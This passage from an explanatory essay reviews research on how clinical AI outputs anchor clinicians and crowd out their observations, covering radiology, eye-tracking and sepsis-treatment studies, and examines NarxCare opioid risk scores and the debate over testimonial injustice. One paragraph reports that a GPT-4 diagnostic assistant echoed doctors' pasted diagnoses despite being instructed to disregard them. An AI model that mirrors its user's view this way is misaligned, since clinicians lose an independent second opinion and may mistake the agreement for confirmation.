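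Their other measure has a similar weakness. It divides the size of the expert's change by the sum of that change and her remaining distance from the AI's figure, ignoring the direction of the change. An expert who first said 30%, saw the AI's 60% and then said 20% would score 0.2, the same as if she had moved a fifth of the way towards the AI, even though she moved away from it. The average on this measure was 0.51.

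The effect of time pressure is harder to dismiss because it appeared on both measures. It may still be partly an artefact, since the experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under the time limit, and that alone would shift some weight to the AI's estimates. But the result makes sense, because someone with ten seconds to judge an image has little chance to check a number that is already there.

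More experienced experts relied less on the AI. On the second measure, the model predicts that someone with over 15 years' experience will score 0.18 lower than someone with under five. Relying less on the AI would protect patients when it was wrong but disadvantage them when it was right.

On average, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate. Their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The results were less favourable around 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that one common genetic test needs to be reliable. A small error near this threshold can change a patient's treatment, while a large correction from 90% to 70% may not. The experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases but replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Some of these switches may have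 been ordinary variation between two looks at the same slide.

### Answering before seeing the output

One possible remedy is to have clinicians record their own answer before the software shows its output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's results and could then revise them.

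The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. The triangle made it possible to measure the AI's influence on radiologists without recording their judgement before they saw its output. A finding at 58% and one at 62% have nearly the same confidence level, but only the second has a triangle. If radiologists are much more likely to report the second, the triangle is probably influencing them.

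At the 60% line, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start, and by 11 points among those who answered first. The second group rarely changed an answer after seeing the triangles, so most of their jump probably reflects real differences between the findings on either side of the line. That leaves about 13 points of the first group's jump as the effect of the triangle.

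| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images where radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Answering before seeing the AI's advice reduced the influence of both bad and good advice. On the clearer findings, seeing the AI from the start raised the radiologists' accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when it was wrong. On those figures, showing the AI first improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This is a rough guide at best, since the differences are small and the study had few participants. The two-thirds threshold also weights all mistakes equally, although overlooking a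 dangerous condition is much worse than reporting a harmless one that isn't there.

The pull was weaker for findings that would need immediate care. Radiologists in the first group reported 67% of the critical findings the AI flagged, and those in the second group reported 65%. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing their main results, so it needs to be tested separately.

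In earlier experiments with non-experts, asking people to answer before they saw the AI's advice had mixed effects. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice, another in which it improved performance only marginally, and a third, their own, with no sign of anchoring. Experts may behave differently because they have established ways of working and more reason to trust their own first answer.

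### Sticking to the first answer

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's results. Those 70 were 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. They may have anchored on their own judgement instead of the AI's results.

The radiologists would have been more accurate if they had changed their minds more often. Their final readings agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, and their accuracy was 90% against the AI's 94%. These figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, mostly on findings that the radiologists reported and the AI didn't flag. However, accuracy was measured against the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, and the images were chosen partly because those radiologists disagreed, so some of the disputes have no clear right answer.

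Clinicians may stick to an answer out of pride. Fogliato and colleagues also mention earlier research on people's reluctance to abandon something they have put effort into, and on the stronger regret people feel about a decision they reversed. But the researchers put more emphasis on the effort it takes to reopen a finished task. A radiologist who has just worked through 33 findings has to go back over them, and most of the time nothing will change. The study can't separate these explanations.

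Answering before they saw the AI's output also seems to have made the radiologists less inclined to ask a colleague. When they reported a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a second opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the group that saw the AI's output from the start. The rates varied a lot between radiologists, and some never asked for a second opinion. But disagreement with the AI may have been a useful prompt to get help, which had less effect once the radiologist had committed to an answer.

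Doctors in a more recent trial were much more willing to revise their answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with a clinician on a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to write their own answers first, using ordinary references such as medical websites. The software then compared each doctor's reasoning with its own and pointed out where they agreed and disagreed.

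The doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's answers and 82% after. Those who saw the AI's answers first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points.

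On those same parts, seeing the AI's answer second raised the doctor's score in 52 cases, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in 83. Changes were far less common among the radiologists, who made 70 in over 10,000. The design of the second step may explain some of the difference. Everett and colleagues showed the doctors a written critique of each diagnosis, then made them choose between revising and keeping their answers, whereas the radiologists could glance at the triangles and move on. The tasks and the software were also very different, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the case again.

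The trial provides little evidence on whether answering first protects patients from bad advice. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it (the paper gives averages of both 87% and 90%), so a stronger pull towards its answers would generally have improved their scores. A proper test would include many cases where the AI was wrong and report them separately, as Fogliato and colleagues did. The comparison of the two analyses also appeared automatically for doctors who answered first but was optional for the others, so order was not the only difference between the groups.

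Everett and colleagues noticed another drawback of having the doctor go first. Doctors in that group pasted their answers into the software along with the case, and those answers seem to have influenced the AI, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 cases where the AI went first. A second opinion is much less useful if it repeats the first, and a doctor may take the agreement as confirmation. In principle, the software could probably avoid this simply by analysing the case before it receives the doctor's answer, then comparing the two.

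### The time it takes

Even an effective remedy will fail if busy clinicians won't use it. Bach and colleagues studied eye doctors at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, who check photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Their software looks for two kinds of small lesion and gives each image a green, yellow or red label. The researchers interviewed seven of the doctors and watched three of them at work.

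When the software labelled all of a patient's images green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each image instead of 15. With ten images per patient, that saves about 100 seconds. Even a doctor who said the colours didn't matter made an exception for patients whose images were all green, though he wasn't sure what determined each colour. Another doctor remembered a large tumour in an image labelled green. The software wasn't built to find tumours, so a green label didn't mean the image was free of them.

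Bach and colleagues then showed six eye doctors a prototype that hid the software's results until the doctor had entered a diagnosis. A doctor who reported an abnormality had to explain why before seeing what the software had found. If the doctor reported no abnormality but the software had found one, the prototype showed the marked image. One doctor called this "the optimal way to do it" if she had unlimited time, but said that "efficiency is king" in her actual job.

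Two of the doctors objected that they would lose the quick overview the colours gave them and have to examine every image from scratch. The other four didn't mind, mainly because they ignored the colours or already looked at the plain images first. Having to write down reasons was unpopular, partly because the doctors already recorded their findings in the patient's notes.

The eye doctors' time saving seems to conflict with the veterinary study, in which both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists in both groups had to answer the same 33 questions, so seeing the AI's output first gave them no obvious shortcut. The eye doctors save time because they look less carefully at images with a green label, and making them look properly first would remove most of that saving. In the trial with 70 doctors, the AI-first group was about a minute faster per case, a difference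 that could have been chance. When the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to a minute and a half and became statistically significant.

Some of the objections were about status. Five of the six eye doctors said the prototype seemed to be checking their work, whereas they currently check the software's. Three of the five liked the idea. The other two already distrusted the software because it mistook harmless pigment for disease, and one compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive. Three of the six also doubted that their diagnoses could get more accurate. Bach and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so they couldn't say whether those doctors were right.

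Asking clinicians to answer before they see the output isn't practical for some tools. A sepsis alert is often the reason a doctor goes to see the patient, so hiding it until the doctor has formed an opinion would defeat its purpose. The procedure suits work where a clinician examines every case anyway, such as reading scans.

Even there, it doesn't have to apply to every patient. Bach and colleagues suggest switching it on from time to time, which would be less irritating and might help doctors stay alert during a long session. If a department hid the labels for one patient in ten, it would keep about nine-tenths of the time saved. It would also learn what its doctors conclude without help, and could use that to measure how much the software changes their conclusions.

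## What clinicians look for, and stop looking for, once they have an output

Anchoring affects how a clinician judges the facts she has, but an output can also affect which facts she notices. *Crowding out* means that she gives relevant symptoms or context less attention or weight because an output is present. The most direct evidence comes from eye-tracking studies of radiologists, and it is mixed.

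### How a fact drops out

The 79-year-old woman from the earlier example has a green sepsis label, and her daughter has noticed that she is newly confused. The label could keep the confusion from influencing her care in three ways. The nurse might search less and never ask the family whether anything has changed. She might hear about the confusion but give it little weight, attributing it to age. Or she might take it seriously but leave it out of the notes because it doesn't seem to belong in a low-risk patient's record, so the night doctor would never learn of it.

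After seeing an AI output, a clinician may search less, give a finding less weight or record less, and researchers need different evidence to detect each change. Her eye movements, questions and test orders can show that she searched less. To show that she gave a finding less weight, researchers need evidence that she noticed it, such as an eye tracker's record that she looked at a growth she didn't report. To show that she recorded less, they need to compare her notes with what the patient said.

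All of these measures also need a comparison with clinicians who saw no output, because people overlook things even when they don't use software. In radiology, for example, finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to miss another, an effect called *satisfaction of search*.

Searching less is sometimes reasonable. Suppose 10 in 1,000 women at a screening clinic have breast cancer, and a tool marks nine of them along with 99 of the 990 healthy women. Only one of the 892 unmarked women has cancer, so a radiologist has good reason to spend more of her time on the marked images. But this reasoning fails if the tool misses more cancers than she thinks, and it doesn't apply to diseases the tool can't detect.

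Many clinicians may assume that a tool misses very little. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, many of those reading the scans trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms (bulges in a brain artery) that it might miss.

### Where radiologists look

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader judged 60 mammograms unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers on their own and 39% with the software.

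On images where the software was wrong, the readers' eyes paused on 0.44 spots per second with the software, compared with 0.47 without it. Their eye movements did not change on the other images. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that the readers searched less hard when the software failed to highlight the right area.

The change in eye movements looks too small to explain the missed cancers. The rate of pauses fell by about 6%, while the share of cancers detected fell by almost half. The rate also doesn't show whether a reader looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

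The readers may instead have become less willing to call women back for more tests. On 14 mammograms where the software had marked something harmless, they correctly cleared a median of 39% with the software and 21% without it. They therefore recalled fewer women both with and without cancer when using the software, and a stricter standard for recall could explain part of both decreases. On the harmless images, the readers made better decisions with slightly shorter pauses, which fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

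AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these images, which came from a woman without cancer and carried three marks. The software scored the two marks on views of her left breast at 35 out of 100 each, and the one on her right breast at 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly reported something suspicious without the software, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, the readers were using the scores to decide what mattered, as well as the marks to decide where to look.

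Some of these changes could also have come from reading the images a second time, since the software always came in the second round. The readers also had little experience with such software, so people who use it every day might respond differently.

In another study, radiologists using AI support looked at less of each image but were more accurate overall. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tested 12 radiologists in 2025 on 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With the software, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds on the area containing the cancer instead of 4.4. Their total reading time didn't clearly change. Their AUROC, the measure of accuracy used for the sepsis scores, rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

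Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is fair if the software marks most cancers. But an average over 150 images can't show whether radiologists became worse at finding any cancers outside the marked areas, which could happen even if they did better overall.

A small Japanese study found that boxes drawn on chest X-rays made radiologists look at more of the image. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, gave three radiologists 180 X-rays, 120 of which showed a single lump in the lung. In one session, the images carried boxes that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers set the boxes to be right 80% of the time and told the radiologists this rate.

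Where a box correctly marked a lump, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent about five seconds longer on the whole image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Being told that one box in five might be wrong may have encouraged them to check. But the session with boxes always came first, so they may also have been quicker in the second session because they had seen the images before.

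The eye-movement results covered only correctly marked lumps, but the study also reports how often each radiologist found the other lumps. Of the images with these lumps, 12 had no box and another 12 had a single box in the wrong place. The results for the images with a misplaced box can be calculated from the study's totals.

| Lumps found | No box: unaided | No box: boxes in use | Wrong box: unaided | Wrong box: boxes in use |
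|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Radiologist 2 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Radiologist 3 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Radiologist 2's answers matched the boxes almost everywhere, so he or she missed 14 of the 16 unmarked lumps he or she found when reading without them. The other two radiologists did slightly better on unmarked lumps with the boxes. An average over all three would hide this difference and suggest a moderate loss for everyone. Three people are far too few to show how common either pattern is, but a hospital that checks only its department's average could miss a radiologist like this one.

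### Looking at a growth and dismissing it

A radiologist can look at an abnormality and still fail to report it. In *Small polyps at endoluminal CT colonography are often seen but ignored*, by Plumb, Fanshawe and colleagues, 42 radiologists watched 30 videos that travelled through a patient's bowel, reconstructed from a scan. Each video contained a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. When the radiologists missed a polyp, they had looked at it 97% of the time.

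The 97% figure probably overstates how often that happens elsewhere, because a video leads the viewer through the bowel, whereas someone reading a mammogram has to decide where to look. Half of the videos included marks from detection software, but the figure doesn't show that the marks made anyone dismiss a polyp. It does show that eye tracking alone can miss an important kind of error, and that getting a clinician to look at the right place may not be enough.

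Laboratory experiments come closer to showing that people give less weight to what they find when the software marks the wrong place. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass on a mammogram when it lay outside the area the software had marked. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment in which people more often judged a cancer benign if the software had marked the wrong place. They had found the mass, so a shorter search can't explain the error. But the same laboratory has seen this effect in only some of its experiments.

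Older research also shows why it is hard to blame the software for every abnormality a reader misses. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell studied chest X-rays with software marks on lung lumps. Even when the marks were always right, finding a lump made readers more likely to miss other abnormalities. The effect was not clearly larger or smaller than in earlier experiments without marks. The readers also seemed to want stronger evidence before reporting anything. Berbaum and Caldwell suggest this may mean that readers searched less for the other abnormalities, but it could equally mean that they saw them and gave them less weight.

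The 2026 article *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a hypothetical radiologist who finds a tumour that an AI has also flagged, stops searching, and misses suspicious specks in the other breast. The scenario is plausible, but the radiologist might have stopped searching even without the AI's flag.

Marks can also keep a radiologist searching. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, software helped radiologists find more cancers that had spread to the liver, without more false alarms, when the analysis counted only what they had reported as suspected cancer. The paper attributes this to the marks drawing attention to further tumours after the radiologist had found an obvious one. The software alone detected 71% of the tumours and did poorly on those under 5 millimetres, so radiologists wouldn't get this help with many of the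 smallest.

Readers can still find a cancer when the software doesn't mark it. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, an older study, readers recalled 29 cancer cases that the software hadn't marked at all. The paper presents this as evidence that the missing marks hadn't misled them. But the readers might have recalled more than 29 without the software, and taking part in a study may have made them more careful than usual.

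### Eight cues for treating sepsis

A doctor deciding how to treat sepsis has to combine many facts, and researchers can't tell from her eye movements which ones she is using. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 25 doctors to think aloud. They were fellows who had finished their general hospital training and were specialising in intensive care.

Each doctor worked through four complicated cases from real hospital records and decided whether to give fluids, diuretics (which remove excess fluid) or vasopressors (which raise blood pressure). An AI helped them with three of the cases. For each case, the AI found the 100 most similar patients in its records and used them to produce up to eight kinds of information, which the researchers call cues.

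| Cue on the screen | What it told the doctor | Effect on what doctors considered |
|---|---|---|
| Typical features | How the patient resembled similar patients | None that the researchers saw |
| Unusual features | How the patient differed from them | Doctors looked for facts that could explain the difference |
| Risk score | The chance of dying or of needing vasopressors | A middling risk prompted small test doses of fluid, while a high or low risk made some doctors surer of a plan |
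| Risk under a chosen plan | Whether similar patients on that plan had a different risk | A difference favoured one plan, while no difference suggested that either would do |
| Frequency of a plan | How often other doctors had chosen it | Some doctors dropped a plan that few others had chosen |
| Consensus | Whether other doctors had mostly chosen the same plan | Agreement swayed doctors who were weighing two treatments |
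| Mention of a plan | That a treatment was an option | Doctors considered treatments they might have overlooked |
| Recommended plan | Which treatment appeared best | Doctors adopted it, adapted it or found reasons to reject it |

Most screens combined several cues, so it isn't always clear which one made the difference, but the effect of mentioning a treatment stands out. One patient in his seventies needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid in his body. Every AI screen for him mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these screens, 12 considered starting diuretics and nine decided to. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them.

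With so few doctors, a gap that size could still be due to chance, but one doctor's account suggests how mentioning diuretics could have influenced decisions. The doctor usually preferred to wait, and said diuretics might not otherwise have come to mind. After seeing them mentioned, the doctor pointed to Richard's excess fluid and worsening breathing. Both facts were already in the record, but the output made them relevant to a decision rather than crowding them out.

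The unusual-features cue also led doctors to look further. For a woman called Deborah, the AI flagged a history of heart valve disease, a reason to limit her fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag spent extra time looking for other signs of heart trouble and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. We can't tell from the study which doctors were right, so Deborah's case shows that a flag can widen the search but not that it improves treatment.

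Even advice that a doctor rejected could prompt them to consider a new explanation for the patient's condition. For Heather, who had low blood pressure and was passing no urine, the AI favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors. One doctor disagreed and, while explaining why, suggested that liver disease might be causing her kidneys to fail. In another case, a doctor puzzling over a surprising prediction realised that a sedative might explain the patient's low blood pressure.

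Some cues from the AI may have encouraged doctors to stop gathering information. The doctors often dealt with uncertainty by giving a small amount of treatment and watching what happened, but they were more likely to commit to one plan when the AI showed no clear difference between treatments or no agreement among earlier doctors. One said, "You've just got to, like, choose one and go with it." That may be sensible if the options are equally good, but two treatments with similar results across 100 patients can have very different results for an individual patient, and a small test dose might have shown which one she needed.

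Doctors who dropped a plan because of a cue didn't necessarily disregard the facts behind the plan. One doctor wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, then saw that almost nobody had done this for similar patients. The doctor changed the plan but kept looking for another way to deal with the excess fluid.

Sivaraman and colleagues didn't try to measure the size of these effects. They studied what doctors said, and a doctor who has stopped thinking about a symptom is unlikely to mention it. Thinking aloud for a researcher may also make doctors more thorough than they would be on a busy shift. A better test for crowding out would be to list the important facts in each case beforehand, then count how many the doctors used with and without the AI.

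### On the wards

Before that experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds in four hospitals. They hadn't yet shown the teams any AI, so these visits indicate what clinicians pay attention to without an output, but not what an output displaces. On a unit for brain conditions, protecting the brain could matter more than the blood pressure targets in a sepsis protocol. If a patient still needed vasopressors after several days, one physician would ask whether the team had missed a source of infection or another cause of the low blood pressure.

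An output that prompted clinicians to question their thinking would be useful. One clinician wanted something to interrupt habitual thinking: "Hey, take a step back and pause." In a later experiment, doctors were interested in seeing a list of a patient's unusual features, but only after forming their own impression. They thought it would help most when a patient wasn't improving.

Sivaraman and colleagues summarise earlier research in which clinicians using sepsis and deterioration alerts often complained that the tools flagged patients who didn't need attention or whose problems they already knew about. They also attribute the modest effect of early sepsis detection on patients' outcomes largely to clinicians not consistently changing what they do. This suggests that many alerts influence clinicians' thinking too little to stop them considering other possibilities.

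Clinicians complain about alerts that interrupt them. A green label marking a patient as low risk doesn't interrupt anyone, and a nurse who asks fewer questions because of it may not realise it. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to whether reassuring outputs lead clinicians to overlook symptoms. A better guide would be how often nurses question the family or repeat an examination for patients with a green label, compared with similar patients whose score is hidden.

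A related weakness of interviews is that they can show whether doctors know what an AI output leaves out, but not whether they remember it during a busy clinic. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, doctors who used an AI to sort chest X-rays knew that it ignored the patient's circumstances and earlier images. One pointed out that it would highlight an infected area as abnormal even if the infection was clearing up.

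Clinicians may also use an output mainly to confirm what they already think. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used software to detect bleeding in the brain. They were much more willing to trust it when it agreed with them. Radiologists who respond this way are unlikely to abandon their own findings because of the software. They might stop looking sooner when it agrees, but a survey can't show whether they do.

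Some writers expect scores to widen clinicians' attention. Boitor, Surcel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, discuss early-warning scores for pregnant women, which combine vital signs and trigger an alert past a threshold. They argue that the scores spare staff from tracking each reading and that an alert interrupts tunnel vision. They present this as theory, without data showing that staff then notice more. A midwife could use the time saved to talk to her patient, or she could visit less often because she relies on the score to alert her to problems.

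### What goes into the notes

None of these experiments compared clinicians' notes with what patients had told them, so they can't show whether an output leads clinicians to record less. But there is reason to think that recording less would matter. In Ly and colleagues' study of emergency departments, doctors ordered fewer tests for a lung clot when the triage nurse's short entry mentioned heart failure. Leaving out a symptom might similarly affect which tests the next clinician orders.

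An omission could also affect the tool, though this is an argument about what could happen and not a finding. If the nurse doesn't record the woman's confusion because her label is green, software that reads the notes can't take the confusion into account, and the label may stay green. The next nurse then sees a green label and a record with no mention of confusion, and may treat them as two separate reasons not to worry.

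A hospital could test whether a risk score crowds out other observations by calculating the score for every patient but showing it to staff on only half of its wards, chosen at random. Researchers would ask patients and families directly about new symptoms, then check how many of those symptoms appeared in the notes. If staff who could see the score recorded fewer of the symptoms it doesn't use, that would be good evidence of crowding out. Staff might also record more symptoms if they return to the bedside after seeing an amber label, so the researchers would need to report green and amber patients separately.

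## Scores that change how far a patient is believed

Scores for opioid misuse, suicide, violence or missed appointments can give a clinician a reason to doubt what a patient says, because they concern what a person does or might do, and the clinician often has only the patient's word for it. A man with a high opioid score who reports terrible back pain may sound as if he is after drugs. A woman with a high score for missed appointments may sound unreliable when she says the bus never came. By contrast, a green sepsis label might keep a nurse from asking a patient's daughter what she has noticed, but it gives the nurse no reason to doubt her answer.

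The best-documented case is NarxCare, an American tool that summarises a patient's history of opioids and other controlled drugs in graphs and three-digit scores. It uses state databases that record these drugs as pharmacies dispense them. More than 20 states and five of the six largest pharmacy chains use NarxCare, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*.

### How a patient gets a score of 632

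According to Bamboo Health's manual, *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), each patient gets separate Narx Scores for opioids, sedatives and stimulants. The first two digits roughly rank the patient against everyone else in the state's database, and the last digit is the number of current prescriptions of that type.

For the opioid score, the software looks at five factors over four periods, from the last 60 days to the last two years. It converts each figure to a scale from 0 to 99, averages the four periods and applies a weight. The manual's sample patient comes out like this:

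| Factor | Average on the 0–99 scale | Weight | Points in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 31.5 |
| Overlapping prescriptions | 57 | 2 | 14.3 |
| Number of prescribers | 77 | 1 | 9.6 |
| Number of pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The points add up to 63, and two current opioid prescriptions make the score 632. Only about 1% of patients score 600 or more.

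The sample patient got drugs from six prescribers and four pharmacies in 60 days. This could be someone collecting pills from doctors who don't know about each other, or a woman with cancer whose surgeon, oncologist and pain specialist all prescribe for her and whose local pharmacies keep running out. Diagnosis isn't an input, so she would score 632 too. If she got everything from one doctor and one pharmacy, she would lose at most 17 of the 63 points, because most of the score comes from her dose and overlapping prescriptions.

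Bamboo Health acknowledges some of this in its manual. It describes a man with a score of 671 who saw 17 prescribers in a year, and notes that he may attend a clinic with many doctors or have trouble getting regular care. It also describes a woman who takes only sedatives but has an opioid score above zero. The company adds those points deliberately, to remind doctors that the two kinds of drug are dangerous together. But a doctor in a hurry could take the score as evidence of opioid use that the woman has truthfully denied.

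The manual encourages clinicians to look at the scores early in the visit, and many hospitals display them next to the patient's vital signs. A doctor may therefore see the score before the patient speaks, as doctors could with the nurses' entries in Ly and colleagues' study of emergency departments. The manual also tells clinicians to check the underlying prescriptions and never to refuse a drug because of the score alone.

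Seeing the scores early can help when the patient can't give an account. In another of the manual's examples, an 81-year-old woman is barely conscious after a fall, and her scores show that she has been getting both opioids and sedatives. The doctor can then consider whether the drugs caused the fall or she is in withdrawal.

### What the validation figures mean

NarxCare also has an Overdose Risk Score, which runs from 000 to 999. Bamboo Health built it by comparing more than 5,000 people who died of accidental overdoses between 2013 and 2016 with about 500,000 patients who took controlled drugs and didn't die that way. The manual calls the score an indicator of the likelihood of an accidental overdose death, but the company's current FAQ says that it "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose.

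| | Original state, 2013–2016 | Second state, 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People who died whom the score flagged | 57% | 63% |
| Other patients whom the score flagged | 19% | 59% |
| Reported precision (share of flagged people who died) | 75% | 52% |

The 75% precision figure overstates the share of flagged patients who died of an overdose. The manual's percentages are consistent only if half of the people counted had died, whereas deaths made up about 1% of the original data. Among 1,000 patients with that death rate, the score would flag about six of the 10 who died and 188 of the other 990, so only 3% of the flagged patients would have died. In the second state, the same calculation gives 1.3%, barely above the 1.2% for everyone in the data.

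Very high scores did carry some information there. Of the 313 people with scores of 600 or more, 13 (about 4%) had died of an overdose, compared with 1% of those below 200. But the other 300 had not, and three-quarters of those who died had scores under 300.

The company gives two reasons why the newer figures are worse. Illicit opioids, which don't appear in the databases, now cause many more of the deaths. And more patients take medicines for opioid addiction, such as buprenorphine, which the score counts as part of their opioid dose. So a woman who tells her doctor she is in treatment may have a higher score because of that treatment. Bamboo Health has since developed a second version that it says performs better, though the manual contains no figures for it.

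In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, independent researchers Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the score from the manual. They got a precision of between 1% and 32%, far below the company's 75%. Much of that gap may come from how common the outcome was. One of their two datasets had one patient with an opioid-related problem for every eight without. At the company's original detection and false-alarm rates, precision in that group would be 27%. Wang and colleagues also predicted different outcomes, such as starting addiction treatment, and they caution against a direct comparison. Their result shows that a doctor can learn little about her own patient from a 75% precision, but it doesn't show that the company's figures are false.

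Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022) summarises a separate test of the Narx Scores. Researchers compared the scores of 1,523 people collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana with their answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use. It would be odd to validate a score against patients' own accounts and then use it as a general reason to disbelieve them, though people may be franker with a researcher than with a doctor who could refuse them a drug.

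A reassuring score can also mislead. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'* reports that a different opioid score, from Epic, flagged only 185 of 2,362 patients who later overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid addiction.

### Pozzi's case for testimonial injustice

The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi (2023) argues in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* that opioid risk scores can cause *testimonial injustice*, Miranda Fricker's term for giving a speaker less credence than she is due. Pozzi's example is Kathryn, who had severe abdominal pain from endometriosis. In July 2020, a hospital discharged her while she was still unwell, and she was told that she might not know "how high some risk scores are in your chart". She knew that she had never misused drugs, but saying so made no difference.

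Pozzi's argument starts from the difficulty of checking pain. An X-ray can confirm a broken bone, but with chronic pain doctors often have little except the patient's word, so they look for signs of whether the patient is trustworthy. Pozzi claims that doctors treat the opioid score as one of these signs, and argues that they have no good reason to, because the score reflects correlations across a population and nobody outside the company can examine it properly. Patients with high scores are therefore believed less than they should be. Pozzi accepts that doctors may doubt what patients tell them, but thinks they should have good reasons.

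The claim that scores matter most where pain is hard to check is plausible. Pozzi cites a study in which clinicians who saw a worrying drug history for a new patient said they would decline to prescribe, unless the patient had an acute problem they could verify. But those clinicians were reacting to the database profile, which a doctor can read without any score.

A doctor may also refuse opioids to a patient she believes. In a companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), Pozzi notes that doctors who prescribe to flagged patients risk being seen as overprescribers and losing their licences. A doctor who fears this might believe that Kathryn is in pain and still send her away. Refusals alone therefore can't show that a score has made doctors believe patients less.

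The complaint about secrecy has weakened since Pozzi's papers appeared in January 2023, because the manual with the inputs and weights came out that September. The inputs themselves are also disputed. Pozzi, citing a legal scholar, lists criminal history, distance travelled and a history of sexual abuse among them. Bamboo Health denies ever having used criminal records, sexual assault history or health-record data, and the manual lists only data on dispensed drugs. Yet a 2021 *Wired* article, reposted by the AI Incident Database, quotes the company's promotional material, which says its model "may include" medical claims, health records and criminal justice data. That wording may have described a plan or an option, so it doesn't settle what data the company used.

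Pozzi's conclusion doesn't depend on this dispute, because there is a better reason not to use the score to judge honesty. Even a perfect overdose score would measure danger, and a patient in danger can still be telling the truth. People in severe pain often need high doses, which raise their scores. The prescription record can sometimes justify doubt, for instance if a man says he has never taken opioids and the database shows five opioid prescriptions last month. But then the doctor's reason is the contradiction, which she can put to him and he can try to explain, whereas he can do little to answer a score of 671.

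Whether the result counts as testimonial injustice depends on the definition. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* points out that Fricker originally required the listener to be prejudiced against the speaker's social identity. By that definition, a doctor who trusts the score equally for every patient relies on it too much but does not commit testimonial injustice. One could answer that many people are prejudiced against drug users and that a high score puts the patient in that group. A broader definition requires only that the patient is believed less than he should be.

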